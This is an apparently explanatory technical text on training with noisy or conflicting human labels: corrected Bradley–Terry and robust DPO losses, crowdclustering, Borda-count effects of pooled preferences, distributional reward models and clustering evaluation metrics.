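This is the log-odds that an answer is right. It is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%, where the answers carry no information. Manduchi and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of 6,000 answers on four data sets. Their method beat C-IDEC in every case, by a margin that grew with the flip rate.

The weight treats a "yes" and a "no" as equally reliable, which is wrong under confusion. In the ten-group example, 36% of "yes" labels are wrong but only 4% of "no" labels. That may be why the method did no better than C-IDEC in most of Nguyen and colleagues' machine tests, even though they gave it the true error rate. On CIFAR-10 with 10.9% of answers wrong, the method scored 74%, against 82% for VolMaxDCC.

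### Bradley–Terry under flips

In similarity judgements "yes" is rare, but in preference comparisons each answer is right equally often if developers shuffle the order of the replies. A 10% flip rate then makes 10% of each kind of answer wrong.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse reply sometimes wins, mostly when the two replies are similar in quality. Flipped labels also make the worse reply win when the replies differ greatly in quality, which is rare under the model. If the true score gap is *d* and each label is flipped with probability *q*, the better reply is recorded as the winner with probability *q* + (1 − 2*q*)σ(*d*). With unlimited comparisons of a single pair, the fitted gap is the log-odds of that probability.

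| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 |

At a 25% flip rate, even a reply that should always win loses a quarter of its comparisons, so no fitted score gap can exceed log 3 ≈ 1.10. Large gaps shrink the most, but the better reply keeps the higher score as long as the flip rate is below 50%. Evenly spread confusion has a similar effect on the similarity loss, pulling memberships towards the centre while the correct group still has the highest membership.

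If annotators compare every pair of replies equally often, flips also preserve the order of the whole set, because they shrink the differences between the replies' expected numbers of wins without reordering them. When the comparisons form chains, the order can change. Suppose reply X's true score is 4 above A's and 2 above Y's, and Y's is 1 above C's. C is then 3 below X and should rank above A. If annotators compare only these three pairs and 25% of the labels are flipped, A's fitted score is 1.05 below X's and C's is 0.80 + 0.47 = 1.27 below X's, so A ranks above C.

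### Corrected preference losses

One correction includes the flip rate in the predicted probability, as the corrected similarity losses do. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\big[q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big].$$

The fitted gap now equals the true gap, given enough data and the right value of *q*. A flipped comparison also does less harm. If the recorded winner scores 8 points below the loser, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gives a gradient of almost 1 on each score, while the corrected loss with *q* = 0.25 gives less than 0.001.

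A second correction keeps the ordinary loss but subtracts the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version for direct preference optimisation, where it is known as robust DPO, and the same formula works for a reward model:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-q)\,L(w,l) - q\,L(l,w)}{1-2q}.$$

*L*(*w*, *l*) is the ordinary loss for the recorded answer, and *L*(*l*, *w*) is the loss for the opposite answer. For a score gap of 2 and *q* = 0.25, the corrected loss is −0.87 for a correctly recorded answer and 3.13 for a flipped one. Three-quarters of the answers are recorded correctly, so the average is 0.13, which equals the ordinary loss for a clean answer.

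The formula is right only on average. For a single comparison, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows in favour of the recorded winner. A flexible network that sees each pair once could therefore keep lowering the loss by exaggerating every recorded preference, including the flipped ones. The denominator also magnifies random variation, by a factor of 2 at a flip rate of 25% and a factor of 5 at 40%. At 50% the denominator is zero and the network can learn nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation.

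Both corrections assume that flips are equally likely for every comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests methods, including robust DPO, on three kinds of simulated flips: random flips, flips that depend on the features of the replies, and flips on clear-cut comparisons. A single flip rate accurately describes only the random flips.

### Reward models trained on noisy comparisons

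*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) confirms that ordinary Bradley–Terry training keeps much of the order but loses much of the score gap when some labels are wrong. It reports experiments in which two small language models were trained as reward models on a public set of human preferences, with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. With DeBERTa, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%.

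The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies shrank much sooner. For DeBERTa, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and for Gemma-2-2B, when 32.6% were. By the formula above, a gap of 2 should halve when about 20% of labels are swapped, and even the smallest gaps should halve by 25%. Gemma's gap took more swaps than that to halve, so the formula doesn't fully describe how a real network trains on limited data. A team that checks only accuracy could easily miss the smaller gap, which matters if the team uses the size of the scores, for example in reinforcement learning.

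Random labels had a similarly moderate effect in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. This is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels, since half of the random labels would be right by chance if there were only two possible answers, but the study used graded preferences. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

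Labelling errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model may mainly increase the amount of data needed. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, they always labelled the reply with the higher score as preferred. In the other, they drew the preferred reply at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly for pairs of replies with similar scores.

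Aouad and colleagues then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies and checked the large model's score for the chosen reply. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without the random choices. The formula fitted slightly less well with the random choices, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out. This doesn't show that uniform flips are equally harmless, since those also affect comparisons between replies of very different quality.

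Some bad data doesn't fit any simple error model. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) mixed human preferences from the chatbot comparison site Arena with examples the site had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged examples could make the reward model worse, especially when they made up a large share of the data.

Driss and colleagues give every training comparison its own weight in the Bradley–Terry loss instead of estimating an error rate. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on a trusted set of 3,000 comparisons, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and repeat. This lowered the weights of the flagged examples and restored the model's performance in almost all cases. The method requires a trusted set and repeated training, but developers can learn the weights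 with a small model and reuse them for larger ones. In a separate test on human preferences without the added bot data, weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

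## Annotators who judge by different standards

The corrections for labelling errors assume that every pair has one right answer, but two careful annotators can disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of tall red, short red, tall blue and short blue objects. One annotator matches objects by height and another by colour, and neither makes mistakes. The table shows the result of pooling their answers.

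| Pair | Height annotator | Colour annotator | Pooled share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same height and colour | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Same height only | Yes | No | 50% |
| Same colour only | No | Yes | 50% |
| Neither | No | No | 0% |

No set of membership vectors gives these probabilities. Two tall red objects always get a "yes", so both must belong wholly to the same group, and the same is true of the other three kinds. Every inner product is then 0 or 1, so none can be 0.5.

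Minimising the pairwise similarity loss therefore leads to a compromise between the annotators' standards. With two groups, a network can put tall red objects in group 1 and short blue objects in group 2, and split the other two kinds evenly between the groups. This grouping matches neither annotator's standard, but its average loss over random pairs is 0.52, while a network that sorts by height alone or by colour alone can't get below 0.56.

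A model with four groups, one for each kind of object, can explain both annotators' answers perfectly if it knows who gave each one. It needs a separate table for each annotator, showing which of the four groups that annotator merges. The single table *B* that VolMaxDCC learns for everyone can match the pooled percentages, but it can't predict either annotator's answers. The pooled table also lacks full rank, because the sum of its rows for tall red and short blue equals the sum of its other two rows. The guarantee of Nguyen and colleagues therefore doesn't apply.

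The number of finer groups doubles with each independent two-way standard, so three standards produce eight groups and five produce 32. Each group needs enough answers to separate it from the rest.

### Crowdclustering

In *Crowdclustering*, Gomes, Welinder and colleagues (2011) use the example of height and colour to introduce a method that gives each worker their own standard. They call the finer groups atomic clusters.

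Workers sort small, overlapping sets of images into piles and are given no category definitions or examples. Sorting a set of 36 images produces 630 pair labels. If each of 1,000 images appears in six sets on average and five workers sort each set, the 835 sorting tasks produce about 526,000 pair labels.

The model gives each image a position *x*, which is a list of four numbers, and gives each worker *j* a symmetric matrix *W* and a threshold *t*. The probability that worker *j* puts images *a* and *b* together is

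$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(x_a^\top W_j\, x_b + t_j\big).$$

This extends the logistic function on free embeddings, which uses the same formula for every annotator. The matrix *W* sets how much each property matters to the annotator, and a higher threshold makes the annotator say "yes" more readily. Suppose an object's position has only two numbers. The first is +1 for tall or −1 for short, and the second is +1 for red or −1 for blue. If *W* is diagonal, the following settings produce four different annotators, each of whom follows the stated rule at least 98% of the time.

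| Weight on height | Weight on colour | Threshold | Says "yes" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Heights match |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Colours match |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | Both match |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | At least one matches |

The last two annotators care about the same properties and differ only in their threshold for calling a pair "similar".

The model estimates the positions, matrices and thresholds together from the pair labels, without being given height or colour. As with free embeddings, the individual numbers in a position have no fixed meaning. A clustering model that infers the number of groups then finds the atomic clusters among the positions. Gomes and colleagues calculate the probability that each worker would merge any two atomic clusters. The resulting table looks like a confusion matrix, but it can reflect a worker's deliberate standard as well as mistakes.

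#### Results on four image collections

On 1,000 photographs of scenes in 13 categories, the method found 11 clusters. One worker, who had sorted 74 sets, separated bedrooms from other indoor scenes. Another, who had sorted 15, put all the indoor scenes together and merged city streets with highways. A third worker had answered largely at random, and that worker's table showed no relation to the clusters.

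Gomes and colleagues compared the method with three others on photographs of ten bird species and on photographs of stoneflies. They scored each result by variation of information, which measures how much you still don't know about each grouping once you know the other. Zero means the groupings are identical.

| Method | Birds | Stoneflies |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdclustering | 1.10 | 2.45 |
| Same model, treating all workers as one | 1.72 | 2.74 |
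| Consensus by matrix factorization | 1.50 | 4.57 |
| Cluster ensembles | 1.26 | 3.84 |

The last two methods received the true number of categories and still did worse. The second row shows most directly how much the individual parameters help, because nothing else in the model changes. For scale, putting ten equally common species in a single group would score 3.3 if the unit is bits. The bird result is well below that, but the stonefly result is much less impressive.

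These tests don't show whether the method can recover rival standards such as height and colour, because the workers were told to sort by species and the reference categories came from one expert. They do show that modelling the workers separately helps to recover a single standard that the workers apply with different skill and care.

The largest test used 37,794 pictures of bags, earrings, ties and women's shoes. The method found these four categories but none of their 27 subcategories. Gomes and colleagues suspected that a worker who sees 36 varied pictures has little reason to separate backpacks from totes. To test this on the scenes, they asked workers to sort only the images from one cluster. Workers separated kitchens, living rooms and offices, which they had previously merged. They also split highways by the number of cars, a distinction that the expert's categories lacked.

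So a worker's standard depends on what else is on the screen, whereas the model uses the same matrix and threshold for all of a worker's sets. With four numbers per position, each worker has 11 parameters, too many to estimate well from a few separate yes/no answers.

### Bradley–Terry and the Borda count

The same problem arises in reward modelling when annotators want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each item by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

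The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the best fit. This means that the model predicts as many wins for each item as the item actually has. If every pair appears equally often, an item with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for every item that can vary independently. It still holds if training adds a penalty on large scores.

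Suppose 51% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Then a majority prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C.

| Reply | Share preferring it to the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% (to B), 51% (to C) | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% (to A), 100% (to C) | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% (to A), 0% (to B) | 24.5% | −0.80 |

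B gets the highest score even though 51% of annotators prefer A. The fitted model also predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. The comparisons with C cause this, because B's single score has to fit both its easy wins over C and its near tie with A.

Whether this result is bad depends on how strongly people feel about the replies. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 49%, so B may well be the better compromise. But comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, everyone values one item at 0. Half the people value a second item at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1. If those two values are changed to 1 and −3, the average is −1. The comparisons split 50–50 in both cases, so no method can determine from them which item has the higher average value.

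They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Leaving this information out slightly improves the answers for most users but greatly harms the few who need it. A chatbot trained on pooled preferences would still learn to leave it out.

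Pooling does less harm when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every item. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry then ranks items by their average value. The ranking can depart from average value when people disagree more about some items than others.

#### Dependence on the other replies

An item's Borda count also depends on what annotators compare it with. In the example, B ranks first if C makes up more than 2% of the replies that annotators see, and A ranks first if C makes up less than 2%, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases.

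*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also affects direct preference optimisation, even with unlimited data. It also describes a related problem with compromise answers. Suppose one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons and rank first.

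They also looked at a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as items to rank and estimated how three political groups valued each one. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, though each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average estimated value. The Borda winner also changed when the answers appeared in the comparisons at moderately different rates.

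Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the 51% in the earlier example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 74.5% to 49%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with its unchanged 51%. Annotators who care about the final model could gain in the same way.

### How often annotators diverge

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement in two human preference datasets for which they had every annotator's answer. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people who scored each reply from 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, but the researchers included them in their analysis.

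They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

To find the reasons, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each set. A pair could have several causes.

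| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One reply complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

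Most of these causes of disagreement are matters of taste or interpretation. Even the errors are mistakes in the replies, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, rather than slips by the annotators. Zhang and colleagues conclude that treating disagreement as random noise is usually wrong, but their sample was small and they agreed only moderately about the causes.

They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each set, using either the majority's choice or every individual answer. The models scored one reply above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The size of this gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs annotators disagreed on, even for models trained on every individual answer.

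This doesn't follow from the Bradley–Terry formula alone, because with enough answers about one isolated pair the model would learn an even split. But the network also learns from comparisons of similar replies, which can make the two scores differ, as the comparisons with C did for A and B in the three-reply example.

Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge also picked a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would therefore get a lower score from this judge.

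### Learning a spread as well as a score

One remedy is to let the reward model express how much people differ about a reply. The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each reply a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version the values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

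where Φ is the normal distribution's counterpart to the logistic function. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.3, the first reply wins 99% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. The other version learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values.

They tested both on a public data set from Anthropic in which people had judged some replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts looked different, so a network could predict the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard.

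They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions compare replies by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of the mean.

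| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

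The benefit came from the cautious comparison, which penalises replies that score well by one standard and badly by the other. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. When replies were compared by their mean scores, both distributional models ranked the harmful reply higher more often than the single-score model did. The test measured the reward models' rankings, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

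The distributions can also show that a data set mixes standards. With the normal version, the replies explained 89% of the variation in value when all the labels were about helpfulness, 77% when they were all about harmlessness, and only 53% when the two kinds of label were mixed.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use more of the annotators' answers. Their version predicts the whole spread of answers for a pair, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. It also takes into account that an annotator who likes one reply will probably like a similar one, whereas the original treats the values of the two replies as independent.

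The next table shows accuracy at predicting individual preferences and at identifying pairs that strongly divided annotators. The second measure is the probability that the model ranks a random strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a random other pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref spotting | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 spotting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
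| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original normal distribution | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised normal distribution | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The revised version identifies divisive pairs better than Bradley–Terry without losing accuracy. Its best gain on each data set is about 0.16, but with a score near 0.6 it still makes many mistakes. It could help a team decide which pairs to send to more annotators, though it isn't reliable enough to replace them.

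### What anonymous answers can't reveal

A score distribution shows that people differ about a reply, but not which people prefer which replies. To serve different users differently, a developer needs either separate parameters for each annotator, as in crowdclustering, or a mixture of annotator types. Fitting a mixture model usually means alternating between estimating each annotator's type and refitting one reward model per type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes recent methods that train a separate language model for each inferred type in the same way.

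Inferring annotators' types is much easier when the data record who gave each answer. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the longer reply 80% of the time while the other picks it 20% of the time. If an annotator picks the longer reply in a single comparison, the chance that they are the first type is 80%. If they pick it in four comparisons out of five, the chance is 98.5%.

If the data doesn't record who gave each answer, every answer could come from a different person, and very different populations can produce the same data. If half the annotators rank three replies A–B–C and half rank them C–B–A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if the two rankings are B–A–C and C–A–B, or if everyone answers at random.

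#### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Raheja and Pochhi state that identifying annotator types requires rankings of three or more replies, not just pairwise preferences. That is too strong if each type follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), mixtures of Bradley–Terry models aren't identifiable in general, but two types are identifiable for almost all parameter values if there are at least five items and annotators compare every pair.

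Four items are too few because they give only six pairs, while there are seven unknowns. Each of the two types has three free scores, and the seventh unknown is the share of annotators in the first type. Five items give ten pairs and nine unknowns. Reward-modelling data rarely meet this condition, because annotators seldom compare even five replies to one prompt in every combination.

Rankings carry more information than pairs. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that four items are generally enough to identify two types under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. *MoPLEx* (2026) shows that rankings of 2*k* − 1 or fewer items can't guarantee identification of *k* types, so two types need rankings of at least four items and three types need at least six. In the *MoPLEx* simulations with three or four types, methods that used only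 pairs did no better than guessing.

A fitted mixture can look convincing even when the data don't determine it. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) therefore warns against reading much into the fitted parameters, and gives a mixture of four types over five items as an example that isn't identifiable.

#### Repeated questions and a "neither" button

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any other formula, that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split. Such choices can't show whether an even split means that half the annotators firmly prefer one reply and half the other, that every annotator wavers, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forced a choice. A developer might personalise the model in the first case, average the answers in the second and ask a clearer question in the third.

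Asking the same person the same question twice separates firm disagreement from wavering. Suppose two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, but one annotator asked twice gives different answers only 10% of the time. The 40-point gap comes entirely from lasting differences between people. If the same annotator also gave different answers 50% of the time, there would be no lasting differences. Adding a "neither" button shows how many people have no preference, so a project needs both the repeated questions and the button to tell firm disagreement, wavering and no preference apart.

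The proof assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of remembering their first answer. Reliable estimates for a single question can also take many answers. The guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 61,000 single answers to sort one question into the right case with 95% confidence when the true values are 0.1 away from the cut-offs. Fewer may be enough in practice, but estimating lasting disagreement across a whole category of questions would be more realistic. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated answers.

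#### The same limit for similarity judgements

Free embeddings with a logistic function can represent the pooled answers about height and colour by placing the four kinds of object at the corners of a square, at (±1.41, ±1.41). The probability of a "yes" is then 0.98 for objects of the same kind, 0.5 for objects that share one property and 0.02 for objects that share neither. Clustering the embeddings would still recover the four finer groups, even though nobody recorded who gave which answer.

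However, the pooled answers don't show which standard each annotator used. The percentages would be the same whether one annotator said "yes" only when both properties matched and the other said "yes" when either did, or both annotators tossed a coin whenever exactly one property matched.

Repeating a question would identify the coin-tossers, but the other annotators all answer consistently. Telling them apart requires asking the same person about two related pairs, such as tall red with tall blue and tall red with short red. Someone who judges by height accepts only the first pair, someone who judges by colour accepts only the second, the strict annotator rejects both, and the lenient one accepts both. Recording an anonymous number for each annotator takes almost no effort, and it makes this comparison possible if each person is given overlapping pairs.

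### The case for pooling

A deployed model often has to act on a single ranking. A chatbot may have no information about the person asking, and Shirali and colleagues point out that a shared standard can be better than personalisation where truth or safety matters more than taste. Training a separate model for each annotator also leaves each model with less data. If 1,000 annotators give 100 answers each, a pooled model is trained on 100,000 answers and a fully separate one on 100.

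Pooling similarity judgements makes sense when researchers already know which standard they want. If the classifier has to recognise dog breeds, an annotator who matches dogs by colour is wrong for that purpose, and a clearer question would fix this more easily than a matrix for each worker. Crowdclustering is more useful when nobody knows the categories yet, because annotators' disagreements may reflect distinctions worth keeping.

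With preferences, it is harder to say what the pooled ranking should be. Shirali and colleagues argue for ranking by the average reward across types. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that preference data can determine. The data can't determine a ranking by the worst-off type's reward, for example, because adding a constant to one type's rewards leaves that type's preferences unchanged but can change which type is worst off.

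The average has problems too. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap measures how consistently someone chooses one reply over another, so someone with a mild but steady preference would count as feeling strongly. Anonymous comparisons also can't determine the average. Shirali and colleagues show that a second answer from the same person allows an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation. If every type of annotator judges every pair, an exact method exists, but it can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss of this direct kind can do better. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding the other pairs, but takes more computing and storage.

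The Borda count doesn't need this extra information, and its insensitivity to extreme values can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the average would serve the low-income students better in the Pell Grant example, but that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could also be dangerous.

A developer who pools the answers can still choose a different voting rule. A model can learn the share of people who prefer each reply to each other reply, instead of one score per reply, and the developer can then apply the rule to those shares. With the 51% and 49% groups, the Borda count picks B, while the Copeland rule, which counts how many other replies each one beats by majority, picks A from the same data.

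## Checking a trained model

Since the numbering of the learned groups is arbitrary, judging them requires a sample of items whose true classes somebody has labelled.

### Scoring groups that have no names

Clustering accuracy is the share of sample items that get the right class when learned groups are matched one-to-one with classes, using the matching that makes this share largest. Ten groups and ten classes allow about 3.6 million matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. If there are more groups than classes, items in the unmatched groups count as errors.

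A tiny sample can make any network look good. If ten photographs, one from each class, happen to fall into ten different groups, the network scores 100%, because each group is matched to the class of its only photograph. It is safer to find the matching on one sample and measure accuracy on another. With 400 items in the second sample, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points.

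Two other common scores need no matching. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much an item's group tells you about its class. Write *H* for entropy, the average uncertainty about a label, with *G* for groups and *C* for classes. A common version is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,\big[H(G)+H(C)-H(G,C)\big]}{H(G)+H(C)}.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs. The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs that the groups and the classes treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. Even a random grouping into ten equal groups would agree with ten equal classes on 82% of pairs. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

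$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI}-E[\text{RI}]}{1-E[\text{RI}]}.$$

Suppose a sample has four dogs and four ships. The table scores three ways of grouping them.

| Learned groups | Accuracy | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of dogs and two pairs of ships | 50% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Four dogs with one ship, and the other three ships | 88% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Everything in one group | 50% | 0 | 0 |

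NMI is highest for the first grouping, while accuracy and ARI are highest for the second. Accuracy is the same for the first and third, though the first never mixes dogs with ships and the third reflects no learning. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) notes that NMI tends to be higher for groupings with more groups. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, found that NMI's biases can change which algorithm looks best. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) warns that ARI can be fairly high for groupings that are far from perfect.

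When the scores disagree, a table of groups against classes usually shows why. Goschenhofer and colleagues gave a network 50 outputs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and trained it without any similarity answers. Accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 87.6% for ten outputs, but NMI was only moderately lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.79. You would expect this pattern if the network had split classes rather than mixed them.

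Sometimes the disagreement may just be a misprint. In the CIFAR-10 results of Nguyen and colleagues with 4.9% of answers wrong, C-IDEC and the plain loss both have 86% accuracy. C-IDEC has an NMI of 0.77 and an ARI of 0.73, while the plain loss has an NMI of 0.73 and an ARI of 0.77. With 8.7% wrong, both have 76% accuracy. C-IDEC then has an NMI of 0.70 and an ARI of 0.59, while the plain loss has 0.58 and 0.70. The two scores are nearly reversed each time, which suggests that the table swaps NMI and ARI for the plain loss. The plain loss's STL-10 result with 15% wrong also suggests a swap. The listed ARI is 0.50 and the NMI is 0.33, but ten groups of similar size with an ARI of 0.50 should have an NMI of at least about 0.49.

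### Held-out pairs

Without class labels, you can still test the network on similarity answers it didn't train on. Plain accuracy is a poor score, though. With ten equal groups, always answering "no" is correct for 90% of random pairs. A network that misplaces 20% of photographs, like the annotator in the earlier confusion example, is correct for 92.9%, so a fairly good classifier scores less than three percentage points higher than a useless one.

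The two networks differ clearly in their error among "yes" pairs, which is 100% for the one that always answers "no" and 36% for the other. Always answering "yes" would bring this error to zero, so the fraction of predicted matches that are wrong matters too. A thousand random pairs contain only about 100 matches, so the 36% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Log loss depends on the network's confidence. Predicting 0.1 for every pair gives a loss of 0.325, which any useful model should beat. The network with 20% of photographs misplaced would score about 0.22 if its probabilities reflected its error rates. If it were completely confident, with probabilities clamped to within one in a million of 0 or 1, it would score 0.98. A high log loss can therefore come from overconfidence as well as from bad groups.

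The held-out pairs should contain only photographs that appear in no training pair, because otherwise the training answers may imply some of the held-out ones. Setting aside 20% of the photographs after collecting random pairs leaves only 4% of the pairs for testing, because both photographs must be in the held-out set. Setting the photographs aside first and then asking about pairs among them requires fewer judgements for a test set of the same size.

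### Estimating the ceiling

Held-out answers contain mistakes too, so even a perfect classifier won't match all of them. Suppose two annotators each err independently at rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$a = (1-e)^2+e^2 = 1-2e(1-e).$$

If 23.09% of answers are wrong, as in the Mechanical Turk data, two annotators should agree about 64% of the time. A project can run this backwards by having two people answer the same few hundred pairs and calculating

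$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

A classifier tested on single answers can reach an accuracy of at most 1 − *e*, or about 77% here. This limit is higher than the agreement between annotators because only one of the two answers being compared can be wrong.

Annotators' errors aren't independent when they all get the same pairs wrong. Suppose all annotators get the same 10% of pairs wrong and err independently on 5% of the rest. They agree 91% of the time, which would imply an error rate of 4.5% if all errors were independent, but the true rate is 14.5%. Annotators who always click "no" agree perfectly and still miss every match. Asking the same person twice can also hide errors if they remember their first answer. Annotators with different standards, however, can disagree without making mistakes. Checking some pairs against known classes, or by hand as Nguyen and colleagues did, catches shared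 errors.

### Broken triangles

Three items A, B and C form a broken triangle if an annotator says that A belongs with B and B with C, but A doesn't belong with C. If every item has one true group, at least one of those answers must be wrong. Counting broken triangles therefore checks the data without any class labels or trained model.

The number of broken triangles is hard to interpret without a baseline. With ten equal groups and 5% of answers flipped at random, only about 3% of random triangles are broken, because most contain at most one "yes". If 23.09% of answers are flipped, 17% are broken. But among triangles with at least two "yes" answers, 77% are broken even at the 5% rate. When true matches are rare, many "yes" answers are false, so a figure as high as 77% is consistent with fairly careful annotators.

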